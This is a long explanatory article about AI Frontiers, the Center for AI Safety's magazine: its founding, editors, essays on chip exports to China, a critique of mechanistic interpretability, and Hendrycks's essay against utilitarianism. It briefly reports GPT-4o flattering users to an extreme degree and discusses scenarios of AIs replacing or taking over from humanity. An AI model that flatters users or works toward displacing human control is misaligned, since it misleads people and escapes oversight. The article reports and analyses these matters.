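# AI Frontiers, the Center for AI Safety's magazine of essays on AI risk and policy

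## What AI Frontiers is and how it began in April 2025

AI Frontiers is an online magazine of essays about artificial intelligence (AI). It covers research, regulation, the economy and security, and it asks specialists to write for people outside their field, including policymakers. It published its first post on 7 April 2025 and was still publishing new essays in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, created and funds the magazine.

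AI Frontiers' *About* page describes the magazine as "supported" by CAIS, but other pages use stronger terms. The magazine's profile of its editor-in-chief, *Dan Hendrycks*, states that CAIS "funds this publication", and CAIS's notice *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition* calls AI Frontiers a platform "we created". *CAIS Publications*, a page on the nonprofit's site, promises readers no advertising or paywall and credits donors with the funding. The magazine therefore depends on a single funder with its own views on AI risk and policy, rather than on subscribers or advertisers.

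Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. The organisation does technical research, argues publicly for safer AI and tries to expand the field, for instance by lending computing power to safety researchers and running a fellowship for philosophers. It is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of professors signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund later sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models.

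CAIS also had some publishing experience. Its *AI Safety Newsletter* began in 2023 as a digest of AI news, and both founders helped write its early issues. In November 2026 the newsletter was still coming out every two weeks, under the names of Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who also works on the magazine. It gives CAIS's own account of events, whereas AI Frontiers was supposed to carry other people's arguments.

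In its welcome post, AI Frontiers (2025) gave two reasons for starting. First, judging AI's effects takes knowledge from many fields, but the debate is scattered across platforms and confined within separate disciplines. Second, experts in fields such as insurance or virology who want the public to hear them have to shout on social media or spend years building a following. The magazine offered them a quicker way to reach technical experts, academics and policymakers. The post gives no figures for either complaint, and on its first day the magazine could have no audience figures to support its promise of reach.

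### From draft to publication

In its welcome post, AI Frontiers invites "scholars, practitioners, and the public" to contribute. On its *About* page, it asks slightly more narrowly for experts, but neither page requires a degree or a professional position. Writers submit drafts through the upload form on the magazine's *Publish an Article* page, which accepts a file of up to 10 megabytes.

Most of the advice on that page is about being understood. The editors suggest that writers first explain the idea in person to someone from another field, then write it the way they explained it. Or they can make a ten-minute slideshow, practise presenting it, and write from that. The theory is that speaking to an outsider forces writers to make the main idea clear.

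The editors then choose by two stated criteria, the importance of the ideas and the accessibility of the writing. The criteria don't include accuracy or originality. The editors may still check for errors, but neither criterion commits them to doing so.

Any rules on sourcing, length, payment or AI-written text would be in the separate Submission Guidelines, which authors should read first, according to the page. It is not known whether the magazine pays contributors or lets them draft with AI. Episodes of the *AI Frontiers* podcast from spring 2026 last 11 to 27 minutes, and the audio version of one April 2025 essay lasts under eight. At about 150 spoken words a minute, these essays would be roughly 1,200 to 4,000 words long.

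Outsiders also can't easily tell how heavily the editors rework a text, but one essay can be compared in two published versions. Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University, published *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (2025) on 3 March 2025 in Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Five weeks later the magazine reprinted it almost word for word as *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), with a note crediting Lawfare. The main changes were that the heading "Ecosystem Documentation" became "A Bird's Eye View of AI Agents" and that Kolt named the colleague who had co-led the underlying study. The essay had already been through one set of editors, so the magazine may edit a raw draft much more heavily.

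AI Frontiers publishes its essays on its website and in an email newsletter. Many are also released as audio, read by a synthetic voice. The audio was apparently added after launch, since the podcast feed's files for the April 2025 essays have a creation date of 17 June. The site labels Kolt's essay "Guest Commentary", but it gives the magazine's own welcome post the same label, so the label doesn't reliably identify guest writers. In the welcome post, the magazine promised new articles weekly. The podcast, which may not include every article, carried eight between 13 April and 19 June 2026, slightly less than one a week.

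### Who chooses

In 2026 the magazine lists the two founders of CAIS in its top two posts, Hendrycks as editor-in-chief and Zhang as executive editor. It also lists Adam Khoja as head of publications, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Wesley Holliday as senior editors, Laura Hiscott as core contributor, and Arunim Agarwal as associate editor.

Hendrycks, the editor-in-chief, also writes for the magazine. His profile lists five articles, the latest a September 2026 attack on utilitarianism at AI companies. The *About* page does not specify who decides on an essay when he is its author, though editors often write for their own magazines and readers can see his name on the piece.

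Scholarly journals try to keep those roles apart through peer review. A journal's editor sends a paper to outside specialists, usually two or three, who examine its methods and evidence before the editor decides whether to publish it. This often takes months, and sometimes more than a year. A researcher in a hurry can post a preprint, a paper put online without waiting for review. The author then decides whether to publish, and the server's moderators do little more than check that it is a research paper on a suitable subject.

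Kolt's work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) gives an idea of the difference in speed. He posted a preprint, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), on 14 January 2025. The Lawfare essay followed in March and the AI Frontiers version on 9 April. The Notre Dame Law Review published the preprint's final form, *Governing AI Agents* (2026), in August 2026, sixteen months after the magazine essay. The comparison is rough because students edit most American law reviews, so this was not strictly peer review, and because the article draws on the economic theory of principals and agents, which the essay leaves out. But the essay was short enough for a legislator's aide who wanted to understand agents in spring 2025 to read over lunch.

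An author can use more than one of these routes. Under its *Author Guidelines*, Communications of the ACM, a long-established computing magazine, may publish a shorter, more accessible version of an article that also appears in an archival journal. AI Frontiers does much the same for research on AI policy, but readers have to look elsewhere for the evidence. For example, Kolt reports that fewer than 10% of the AI agent developers in his team's survey disclosed an outside safety evaluation, and readers have to go to the survey to check that figure.

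On LessWrong, by contrast, a web forum that hosts much of the argument about AI safety, members publish first and readers judge afterwards by voting and commenting. An error can last an hour or years, depending on who reads the post. LessWrong lets authors include AI output that falls below its usual standard if they label it and set it apart from their own prose. Some journals go further. One on the Public Knowledge Project's platform tells authors, in its *Author Guidelines*, to state which AI model they used and exactly what they used it for.

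Transformer, a news outlet about AI, is closer to AI Frontiers in subject and readership. Its editors also choose what runs, but they decide from a short pitch. For a reported story, they want the pitch to include examples of people the writer might interview. Opinion pieces are ideally 800 words long, preferably tied to recent news, and the standard fee is $200. A writer can learn within days whether to go ahead with a piece. AI Frontiers asks writers to upload a draft first, so they risk more work on a piece that may be rejected, but its essays have room for arguments that need more than 800 words.

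The venues also differ in how critics can respond. On LessWrong, a critic can post a rebuttal directly under the post the same afternoon. In a journal, the rebuttal may be a letter or a second paper published long after the first. Readers of AI Frontiers can comment on the newsletter edition, but a critic who wants equal space has to submit an essay, which the same editors can reject. Hendrycks does not face that obstacle when he answers his own critics. One of his five articles, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replies to critics of his proposal that states should deter one another from rushing to build superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage such projects.

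### The six launch essays

On 15 April 2025 CAIS announced the magazine to its newsletter subscribers and picked out six essays. In the order in which the Center for AI Safety presented them:

- Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, argue that if superintelligence really brought decisive military power, racing for it would invite a Chinese attack, leave too little time to make the system controllable, and give whoever ran it more power than Congress or the courts could check.
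- Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, opens with an invented encyclopedia entry on a computing shortage of 2028 to 2031, and wants policy to make AI's scarce ingredients plentiful.
- Murray (2025), in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, would have AI companies borrow habits from older trades, such as the bank's practice of giving each type of risk a named owner.
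- Kolt, in the essay from Lawfare, describes a database of 67 AI agents and calls for lawyers and computer scientists to work out their governance together.
- Andy Zou, a cofounder of the security company Gray Swan AI, and Jason Hausenloy, in *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, hold that developers can make a closed model reasonably secure with careful engineering and monitoring, while the same may be impossible for an open one.
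- Hausenloy, writing alone, opposes the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

Three of the six had an in-house author. Two had Hausenloy, whom CAIS's announcement calls a staff writer of AI Frontiers, and the third had Corin Katzke, whom it identifies as an author of the *AI Safety Newsletter*.

Katzke's case is less clear than Hausenloy's. According to a note under his essay, "guest contributors" adapted it from a report by Convergence Analysis, a research group. The preprint, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), also lists Convergence Analysis as his affiliation. But according to *Corin Katzke*, a later profile by the legal research institute LawAI, he worked at CAIS before law school. He seems to have been affiliated with both organisations, though the essay mentions only one. A stricter count would be two in-house essays and one mixed case. Either way, staff wrote a large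 share of the first essays in a magazine that had just been presented as a platform for outside experts. This is not very surprising, since a new magazine needs essays before many outside writers have heard of it.

The magazine was founded partly to give writers an alternative to social media, but its outside contributors already had other outlets. Kolt had Lawfare, and Katzke and Futerman had a preprint and a research group's report. The magazine could still give them different readers, since a law professor's essay now appeared beside one on chip exports and another on bank-style risk committees. This is roughly what the welcome post meant by getting debate out of its silos.

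The six essays vary less in opinion than in discipline. Five are about AI that is dangerous, badly governed, easily abused or in a rival's hands. Only Frazier treats a shortage of AI as the main danger.

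## The first year's writers and arguments, April 2025 to spring 2026

Staff wrote up to half of the launch essays, but only roughly one in six of those that followed. The Center for AI Safety's podcast feed lists 43 essays between 18 April 2025 and 2 March 2026, and seven of them are by Hendrycks, Khoja or Hiscott. Hiscott wrote or co-wrote six of the seven. The staff share may be a little higher, since the feed rarely names an author's employer, and Simon Goldstein, now a senior editor, co-wrote another essay in May 2025.

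If the feed is close to complete, the magazine also slowed down, publishing 32 of the 43 articles by the end of September and 11 in the next five months, well short of the promised weekly article.

### Who wrote

Policy researchers were probably the largest group. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that critics of AI safety are often wrong to call its advocates anti-technology. She used a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between people who look for the one best way to run society and people who want its future left open. She added that advanced AI could itself threaten an open future. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Grace Werner wrote *America First Meets Safety First* with the Trump administration in mind. They accepted that the US would compete with China but warned that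 unlimited confrontation would endanger both countries and everyone else.

The academics tended to draw on their own fields. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, started from mass layoffs at the payments company Block. He argued that the effect of automation on workers also depends on what machines do to prices, and on the bottlenecks that remain. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods described their experiments on people using AI in safety-critical work. In one, published in npj Digital Medicine, AI help made nurses either slightly better or much worse at telling which patients were in an emergency. This is close to what the welcome post had promised, because few readers who follow chip policy would otherwise come across a nursing study.

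Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, described how the government responded when AI-generated scam advertisements flooded Taiwanese social media. Officials sent 200,000 text messages at random asking citizens what to do, and 447 people then discussed the problem in groups of ten. By Tang's account, parliament backed new laws unanimously within months and the advertisements were gone by 2025. Tang offers this as a model for deciding how AI should behave. But the account comes from a participant, and people can agree that fraud is bad more easily than they can agree on what a chatbot should say about abortion.

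Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. He argued in his essay that openly releasing AI as capable as human experts would lead to humanity's replacement. David Kirichenko, one of the journalists, had spent time with drone units in Ukraine and reported that soldiers there were disguising themselves as civilians to evade drones.

The magazine labelled four of these pieces as republished. Toner's essay came from her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, and Anton Leicht's essay on whether other countries can stay neutral in the AI race came from his newsletter. Edward Parker's essay on whether language models can make scientific discoveries came from the think tank RAND. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders contributed an excerpt from their forthcoming book on AI and democracy.

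The editors also published people who disagreed with each other, and with the editor-in-chief. In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold criticised Hendrycks's deterrence plan. Threats of sabotage work only if governments can see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that they can do so safely:

- Spies would need good proxies for AI progress.
- Progress might outrun their observations.
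- Developers might spread the work over many sites.
- The spying itself could provoke a conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September, which ended the exchange. Arnold had at least as much space as they did, since his essay runs to 24 minutes of audio and theirs to 21.

The magazine also published opposing essays on liability and open models. Kevin Frazier, who wrote the launch essay on abundance, argued in June 2025 that the US was not ready for AI liability, partly because judges and state governments lack the expertise. Gabriel Weil answered him by name eight days later. Two weeks after Aguirre's essay, Ben Brooks argued that precaution should not keep open models, which anyone can download and modify, behind the best closed ones.

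### Selling AI chips to China

About a third of the 43 essays concern rivalry between states, mostly the US and China. From the magazine's first week, writers kept returning to whether American companies should sell China the chips that run AI. The US government changed its export controls, which limit such sales, several times over the year, and writers often had to catch up with the changes.

*Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) began the series on 14 April 2025. It discusses the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to fall just outside the existing export controls. AI Frontiers' profile *Jason Hausenloy* describes him as an independent researcher.

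The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it, which is called inference. Developers train a model once, at great expense, but run it each time someone uses it. Newer "reasoning" models do far more computation while they answer. So Hausenloy argued that even if H20s don't help Chinese companies build better models, they let those companies serve more users and run more AI agents at once. Outside evidence supports him on the hardware. According to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*, the H20 is about 20% faster at inference than the H100, a better-known Nvidia chip that the US had already banned from sale to China.

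Other parts of the essay are weaker. Hausenloy asserts but doesn't establish that a nation's power is directly proportional to its number of chips. He also takes the rise in Nvidia's sales to Singapore, from about $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, as a strong sign that chips were reaching China. Some probably were, but billing figures alone don't show how many, because a company can buy through a Singapore office and install the chips anywhere. He quotes two supporters of controls and no opponent, though he does mention Nvidia's main objection, that a ban would speed up China's own chip industry. He answers that China will build that industry as fast as it can anyway.

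He wrote just after reports that the Trump administration had shelved a plan to restrict H20 sales, and he urged it to send Nvidia a letter blocking them. That same week Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed controls after all and that the company would take a $5.5 billion charge, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*. The controls made the essay out of date within days, too soon for it to have caused them.

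Later in 2025 the administration relented on the new controls too. Twenty former national security officials and other experts protested to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's H20 chip would help China's military, according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, and Nvidia rejected the criticism. The government then allowed the sales in return for a 15% export fee, which ChinaTalk discussed in *EMERGENCY POD*.

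#### Checking where a chip is

A ban also has to stop smuggling. In May 2025 the journalist Scott J Mulligan wrote that tens of thousands of controlled chips were being smuggled each year. He examined one possible remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the bill on 9 May, and members of both parties had introduced it in the House six days later.

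One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies at once, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the round trip covers the distance twice, a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice, signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres, and a reply from Shenzhen would take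 at least 26 milliseconds.

The test can show that a chip isn't in China, but it can't prove that one is. A reply after 40 milliseconds might come from China, or from a data centre in Singapore with a congested connection. Inspectors can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, which removes most random delays. They also need the chip to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. The scheme still fails if someone extracts the key.

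Location checks do nothing about chips that the government allows Nvidia to sell, and for those the question is whether export controls work at all. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, gave the most mixed answer in the series in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He judged the controls by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. He found that limits on chipmaking tools had slowed China's chip industry considerably. Limits on the chips themselves had caused difficulties for Chinese labs but had not stopped them from producing highly competitive models. This weakens the case for expecting a chip ban to keep Chinese AI far behind, but it matters less to Hausenloy's argument, which was about how widely China could deploy its models.

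#### The H200 and after

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip but refused to allow the B30A, a version of the company's newer Blackwell design made for China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Hiscott replied in AI Frontiers on 16 December, about a week after the approval, with *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*.

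Hiscott was arguing against White House officials who held that the US would win the AI race by getting the rest of the world to depend on American technology. One adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had equated winning with market share. Hiscott answered that China didn't have enough chips to take that market from American companies, and that selling China more chips would weaken the rest of the American AI industry. She proposed renting the technology to foreign customers instead. This is a better offer than a plain ban because American companies would still earn money, and they could cut off a customer later, which is much easier than taking back a chip already shipped to China.

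The government went ahead with the H200 sales, and on 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule governing them, as *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* recounts. The next month Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the chips would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power when training frontier models, at least in the short term. The stakes had therefore grown since Hausenloy's essay, which was mainly about running models China already had.

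In an essay of 2 February 2026, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula argued for closing the remaining gaps in US export controls on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. This memory makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip. The US restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled seven million Samsung units in the month before the rules took effect.

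Their proposal conflicts with the H200 policy. Each H200 includes high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese company that can buy the finished chip has less need to buy the memory separately. Tighter memory controls would still slow Huawei's attempts to make a rival chip, but they would do little to limit AI companies that buy from Nvidia.

On 13 April 2026 the magazine published an essay by Phillips-Robins and Tan on how the US could keep its lead over China in computing power while still selling chips there. The essay takes those sales as its starting point, unlike Hausenloy's and Hiscott's. Once sales are policy, the practical question is how many chips to sell, and an answer may be more useful to a government official than another argument for a ban.

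### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what an AI model does by finding the internal parts and circuits responsible. In May 2025, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by the magazine's editor-in-chief, argued that this was the wrong way to study AI models and that a decade of work had produced almost nothing.

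Their theoretical argument is that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver may not be able to say why she took one parking space rather than the next.

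Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that leading models are too large to explain briefly. The file that stores such a model's abilities takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

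This is a good argument against explaining a whole model at once, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour. A safety researcher may only want to know whether a model is lying in a particular conversation, and a doctor can find a blocked artery without a complete theory of the body. Experiments can test whether such narrow explanations are reliable enough, and the essay goes on to discuss some.

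It lists five disappointments. Pictures of what excites a single neuron in an image model were often strange or mixed unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The fifth is sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, each ideally matching a concept that people can name. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

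The essay concludes from this that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The examples are real, but the authors chose them and never list the field's successes to weigh against them. Saliency maps are also an odd inclusion, since they relate a model's output to its input and aren't a method for finding circuits.

The first sentence is also wrong in the newsletter edition, where it has Google DeepMind announcing that it was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The website has a narrower, correct version, in which DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. This version matches later passages in both editions. It is unclear which wording came first, and neither edition has a note about the change. A legislator's aide who read only the newsletter could have concluded that one of the world's main AI labs had given up on the field.

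Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop this method, which the essay only partly discloses by saying that "we" have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The essay presents five case studies of what went wrong with mechanistic interpretability, but it covers representation engineering's successes in one sentence, without figures, and mentions none of its failures.

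#### The replies

No interpretability researcher answered in the magazine, at least in the podcast feed up to March 2026. Two readers commented under the newsletter edition. One objected that representation engineering has a doubtful assumption of its own, that concepts lie along straight, fixed directions inside a model. The other, who signed as John, had studied a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. He found that 13 of the 15 individual features had almost no effect when removed, which fits the essay's argument. But groups of features that were active together had effects up to seven times as large as the best single feature. He had found the groups with sparse autoencoders, so one camp's tool produced the kind of result the other camp wanted. This is one small study described in a comment, but it suggests that the two approaches are less distinct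 than the essay presents them.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, gave a fuller defence in August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which answers sceptics in general and doesn't mention the essay. He points out that people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, while biologists have neither advantage and haven't given up. He also lists practical gains, such as the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, which led to better designs for another type of model. That contradicts "roughly nonexistent", although Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

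Potts concedes that interpretability still has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit inside the model. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and fund interpretability as a long-term investment. Hendrycks and Hiscott would also let some of the research continue, and they differ from Potts mainly on how much to spend.

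The most telling response was a change of plan at DeepMind. Neel Nanda leads its interpretability team, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, calls him one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability. In late 2025 Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. It would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on tasks with testable results. So the essay was largely right about the ambition to reverse-engineer models, and Nanda came to a similar view within the year. But his team went on studying the insides of models, and the essay's advice to assume that the approach "will not work out" goes further than his change of plan supports.

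### Whose views were missing

The magazine published a wider range of views than its launch essays suggested. Brooks defended open models, while Aguirre called them a threat to humanity. Cameron Berg argued that today's AIs have a real chance of being conscious. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that underlies many proposals for an international AI agency. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil wanted investors to take on some of the risk of an AI catastrophe through bonds.

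The gaps are easiest to see in the two debates above. Nobody from Nvidia or the White House argued for selling chips to China, so readers saw that argument mainly in essays written to refute it. Nobody who works on mechanistic interpretability defended it. The editors may have invited such essays and been turned down. Nvidia has little reason to write for a magazine funded by a safety nonprofit when it can speak to the president directly.

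Judging by their titles and openings, none of the 43 essays is mainly about discrimination by AI systems, police surveillance or the environmental impact of data centres, which are central concerns for many of AI's academic critics. None argues at length that AI will change much less than its makers predict. Hardly any contributors doubted that very powerful AI was coming, though they disagreed about what to do with it.

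## The 2026 essays against utilitarianism and effective altruism

In its first year the magazine mostly published arguments about policy. In autumn 2026 it also ran two essays attacking the moral views of people who work on AI. The essays criticised utilitarianism and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruists have supplied much of the money and many of the researchers in AI safety, the magazine's own field.

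The editor-in-chief wrote the first attack. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published on 9 September, Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines. By utilitarianism he means total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one producing the largest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

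1. Total utilitarianism ignores species. The same amount of pleasure counts equally in a person, a shrimp or a machine.
2. AIs may become sentient, and could then have a far greater capacity for wellbeing than humans, because there could be more of them and each could get more pleasure from a watt of power.
3. People who hold this view, or lean towards it, have a lot of influence in AI companies.
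4. Real decisions may set human survival against the total sum of wellbeing.
5. So the US government should block that influence, once AI can do enough of the research for companies to depend less on individual experts.

The first two premises adapt an old objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Hendrycks argues that if AIs were like this, utilitarianism would lead to successionism, the view that AIs should, or may rightly, replace humans.

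For the fourth premise, Hendrycks imagines a public vote to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who believe that AIs would govern better might release AIs capable of taking over, with no guarantee that humanity would survive. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a nearly perfect future for AIs. His argument therefore depends on predicting how particular people would behave, as well as on what their theory implies.

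### The evidence about AI companies

The essay's only figures on how common such views are in the industry come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better, and about 5% because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks treats the first group as utilitarians and the second as accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence and energy use.

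These are Critch's impressions, not survey findings. In 2024 he estimated, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% and perhaps as many as 10% of AI developers accept human extinction, for whatever reason. The people who discuss extinction with him aren't a random sample of the industry. Some of the 10% may also not be utilitarians, since a person could think AIs morally superior because they would be more honest or less violent.

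Hendrycks's main evidence of influence inside the companies is that people with backgrounds in effective altruism work there. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and is now a strategist at Anthropic. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists lead the alignment work at OpenAI and DeepMind, but doesn't name them. Such a background makes utilitarian sympathies more likely, but it is weak evidence of whether someone would gamble with human survival.

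The essay's most damning quotations come from people Hendrycks classes as accelerationists. One of them, the Turing Award winner Rich Sutton, said that extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back. Yet Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous, partly because Critch's estimate for them is twice as high and partly because they can argue openly in the language of compassion. On the utilitarian side, he quotes Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. Both have worked at the think tank Forethought. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

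A journalist's article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, gives him some outside support. It describes a meeting of successionists attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They may have come out of curiosity, but the idea clearly has an audience in the industry.

### What Shulman and Bostrom proposed

Hendrycks's main philosophical source is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. He says it describes a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which he compares to living in a terrarium. He takes this as a sign that utilitarians would favor AIs over humans if they had to choose.

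The figures are correct, but Hendrycks leaves out the reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: everything for humans, everything for AIs, and 99.99% for AIs with 0.01% for humans. They expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today. They suggest that the split may be over 90% as desirable for humans as having everything, while a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing. They recommend making it less likely that either humans or AIs get everything, and they end by favouring a future with a "greatly flourishing human population".

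In the paper, Shulman and Bostrom also write that, from a "simple utilitarian perspective", people ought to transfer all resources to such AIs and let humanity perish once humans are no longer useful. That sentence would have helped Hendrycks more than the split. But Shulman and Bostrom are describing what the theory implies, and they go straight on to the many ethical views that reject it. The paper therefore confirms his first step, that total utilitarianism can recommend replacement, but it is poor evidence that philosophers interested in AI wellbeing want it.

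Hendrycks also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of making the utility monster more palatable by renaming it a "super-beneficiary". He is right that the new name is gentler. They wrote "utility monsters" in an earlier draft, and an Alignment Forum page, *Super beneficiaries*, defines the new term as a "non-pejorative synonym".

### Eigenism

As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a moral theory that weights care for others by how closely connected they are to oneself. He calls it "one formal theory that tracks commonsense morality". He doesn't mention in the body of the essay that he invented it.

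Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that identity comes in degrees. A person is a pattern of memories, values and relationships, and other people carry parts of it. To judge an outcome, an Eigenist multiplies each being's wellbeing, *w*, by its connectedness, *c*, and adds up the results:

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. In Hendrycks's preferred version, the values of *c* add up to 1, and everyone who carries a piece of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for that piece. If only two sisters remember a childhood holiday, each gets half the credit for that memory, but each English speaker gets almost no credit for the language because so many people speak it.

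The paper estimates these weights for a typical person:

| Who | Weight of each | Number | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 1 | 0.085 |
| Companion AI, if sentient | 0.070 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 1 | 0.0038 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 trillionths | 300 million | 0.0022 |
| Foreign stranger | 0.63 trillionths | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |

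Suppose a parent can raise someone's wellbeing by 10 units. Doing so scores 0.85 for their child and 0.20 for their best friend, a ratio of about four to one that most people would accept. But raising the wellbeing of every foreigner on Earth by 10 units scores only 0.049. By these weights, helping one's child is about 17 times as important as giving the same help to each of 7.8 billion foreigners.

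Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and some of the inputs "informed guesses". He adds that aid does much more for the poor than for the well-off, and that people have other reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from living among others who disapprove of cruelty. These points soften the result, but each of the 7.8 billion would still have to gain 17 times as much as the child before their claim equaled the child's.

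Hendrycks objects to utilitarianism because it could put AIs before people, but his own theory also does this when the AI is a close friend. If the companion AI is sentient, his theory gives it about ten times the weight of all human strangers combined. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that a principle favouring members of one's own community would also favour AIs that had joined it, perhaps over human strangers on the other side of the globe.

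Hendrycks wants AIs to form close ties of this kind, building up long private histories with particular people so that losing a human companion would mean losing part of themselves. An AI would have little reason of its own to protect anyone else, but he hopes that many AIs with different companions would unite against an attack on humanity.

#### How it blocks replacement

The rule about sharing credit stops huge numbers of AIs from outweighing humanity. Suppose a community has a billion people, each with a wellbeing of 100, and 1% of the community's pattern is generic knowledge that any newcomer would share. Now add 99 billion AIs whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each.

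A total utilitarian sees the sum rise from 100 billion to 199 billion. An Eigenist weighing the community's interests starts with a score of 100, because the weights add up to 1. The newcomers take 99% of the generic 1% of the weight, which shifts about 0.0099 of the total weight from lives at 100 to lives at 1. The score falls to about 99.02. Adding more AIs could never reverse the loss, though it would never take the score below 99.01.

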